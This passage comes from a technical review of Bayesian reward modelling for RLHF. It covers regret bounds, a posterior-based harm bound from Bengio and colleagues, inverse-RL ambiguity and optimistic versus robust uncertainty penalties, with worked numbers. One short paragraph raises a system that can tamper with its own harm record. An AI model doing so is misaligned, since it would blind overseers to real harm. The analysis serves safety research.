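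Saturation also affects the bound through a factor κ, which must be at least the reciprocal of the choice curve's smallest slope. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the logistic curve, but that curve's slope never exceeds ¼, so κ must be at least 4. For reward gaps up to 10, κ must be at least about 22,000.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, need no entropy condition because they assume finitely many states and actions. They put a Gaussian prior on a linear reward, draw two sets of parameters from the posterior in each episode, and ask a rater to compare the behaviour of the two resulting policies. After K episodes, the regret of the final policy is at most of order

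$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. For language models, where states are pieces of text, S would be astronomically large.

The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model but may have an inaccurate estimate of the reward weights. The bound tends to zero even when the estimate is inaccurate. That can't be right in general if the same estimate determines every label, because a learner can then infer only the rater's estimate from the labels. Suppose there are two actions, the true reward difference has a standard normal prior, and the rater's estimate adds an independent standard normal error. A learner who knows this estimate exactly still picks the wrong action 25% of the time. Convergence to zero is more plausible when the rater's estimate is accurate.

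A bound on regret averaged over the prior also allows failures at truths to which the prior gives probability zero. For example, the earlier prior with a smooth half and a rough half is inconsistent when annotators are exactly indifferent, but it gives exact indifference probability zero, so its average regret can still be small.

### A bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) seek a guarantee for the true theory itself, where a theory specifies the probabilities of observations and of harm. They assume that there are countably many theories and that the true one, τ\*, has positive prior probability. Their first result also assumes that observations are independent and that no two theories give them the same distribution. The posterior probability of τ\* then tends to one by Doob's theorem. No entropy condition is needed because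 τ\* has positive prior probability.

Eventually τ\* has the highest posterior probability. For a proposed action, let f(τ) be the probability of harm under theory τ, and let τ̃ be the theory that maximises P(τ | data) f(τ). Then

$$P(\tau^* \mid \text{data})\,f(\tau^*) \le P(\tilde\tau \mid \text{data})\,f(\tilde\tau) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\tilde\tau \mid \text{data}) \le P(\tau^* \mid \text{data}),$$

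so f(τ\*) ≤ f(τ̃). The analyst can therefore use the harm probability under τ̃ as an upper bound. It applies to every action, however rare in the data, because the posterior concentrates on τ\* itself rather than on a neighbourhood defined by Q. But the result doesn't give the number of observations after which the bound holds.

A second result drops the independence assumption and allows different theories to predict the same observations. The inverse of the posterior probability of τ\* never increases in expectation. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of τ\* never falls below δ times its prior probability. The analyst ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior probability of τ\*, then with probability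 at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability among the retained theories is at least as high as the true harm probability at all times and for all actions.

This approach makes the system cautious about rare responses. If two theories agree on everything observed but disagree about an untested response, the data never change the theories' relative probabilities. The system must reject the response if either theory predicts too much harm, as long as the analyst retains both.

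How much reward this caution sacrifices depends on the prior probability of τ\*. Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated task with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward vectors, in which too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the episode. For δ = 5% and equal prior probabilities, α must be below 0.00005. The system rejected almost every action and earned little reward when α was close to zero, while explosions were frequent when α was close to one because it rejected few actions. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a simpler rule that averages the harm probability over the posterior.

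A countable model removes the entropy condition, but its complexity still matters through the prior probability of the truth. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights, for example, has 2^(112 billion) possible settings, so a uniform prior gives each one a probability of 2^(−112 billion). If every setting gave a different reward function, identifying one would take at least 112 billion labels, since each label provides at most one bit. The true reward function might also not match any setting, in which case the harm probability under the closest theories need not bound the true harm probability.

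### Uncertainty that more data can't remove

Some uncertainty remains even when the posterior is consistent. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour instead of comparisons. It estimates the likelihood using demonstrations for other tasks with known rewards. Its consistency theorem assumes a closed and bounded set of reward functions with finitely many parameters and a prior that satisfies Schwartz's KL condition. As both kinds of demonstration accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the reward functions that produce the same behaviour as the true one. The theorem gives no convergence rate and doesn't distinguish between these functions.

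This ambiguity is harmless as long as all the functions in the class recommend the same decision. In one of their simulations, an agent moves on a grid of 25 squares, and only one corner has a positive reward. The posterior mean correctly gives that corner the highest reward but is wrong about some other squares. An agent that maximises the posterior mean reward still goes to the corner. But if something blocked the corner, the agent's next choice would depend on those errors.

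The undetermined constant doesn't affect which response to a prompt is best, but it matters if the system uses an absolute threshold, such as sending any response with a reward below 0 to a human reviewer. In the sky example, suppose the two scores have independent standard normal priors and the labels establish that the short response is better by exactly 1. The posterior probability that the short response's reward is below 0 is still 24%, and more comparisons between the same responses can't change it.

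The meaning of the labels can also be ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when the system records harm. No observation distinguishes them while the recording works correctly, but they imply different actions once the system can tamper with the record.

### Averaging over uncertainty or penalising it

A policy needs a single score for each response, so the developer must decide how uncertainty should affect that score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two formulas for a response whose reward r has a given posterior:

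$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big], \qquad \tilde r_{\text{rob}} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The optimistic formula treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages it over the posterior. The robust formula assumes that an adversary can replace the posterior with a worse distribution but pays β times the KL divergence between them. If the posterior is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the two scores are μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). For example, with β = 0.05:

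| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Optimistic score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Training multiplies the reference policy's odds of B over A by e²⁰ under the optimistic score, e⁴ under the mean and e^(−12) under the robust score.

A Bayesian who maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the posterior mean, because the objective is linear in the reward and uncertainty adds neither a bonus nor a penalty. Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic formula as Bayesian, but its bonus for uncertainty arises only from averaging e^(r/β) instead of r. The bonus might be useful for exploration, but in a final policy it favours the responses the developer knows least about.

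The robust formula unifies several rules for combining an ensemble's scores. It approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β tends to zero. Its normal approximation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues recommend this approximation for small ensembles, but it can be far too pessimistic when β is small. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0. With β = 0.05, the exact formula gives 0.08, while the approximation gives −0.98, which is below the lowest score in the ensemble.

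A penalty can prevent the failure with rare bad responses, but only if the posterior is uncertain about them. With the earlier numbers, a standard deviation of at least 0.23 in their reward keeps them below 1% of the policy's output. If the standard deviation is half that, they make up about 97%. The penalty therefore depends heavily on well-calibrated error bars, which posterior contraction doesn't ensure. Under a Gaussian process prior with a squared exponential kernel, the standard deviation returns to its prior value far from the data. But a Laplace approximation on fixed features can give a bad response a small standard deviation if the features don't capture its flaw.

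When a lower bound L on the reward holds for every response, a simple argument shows the benefit of pessimism. Let π̂ maximise the KL-penalised objective with L in place of the reward, let π be any other policy, and write J for the true objective and J_L for the one that uses L. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J_L(\hat\pi) \ge J_L(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0-L\big].$$

The loss relative to π depends only on how loose L is on the responses that π produces. If π is the reference policy, no density ratio appears, so overrated rare responses can do little damage. However, L must hold on all responses that π̂ might favour, including those that annotators never compared. Separate 95% credible intervals for each response don't ensure this, because training can select the responses whose intervals are wrong.
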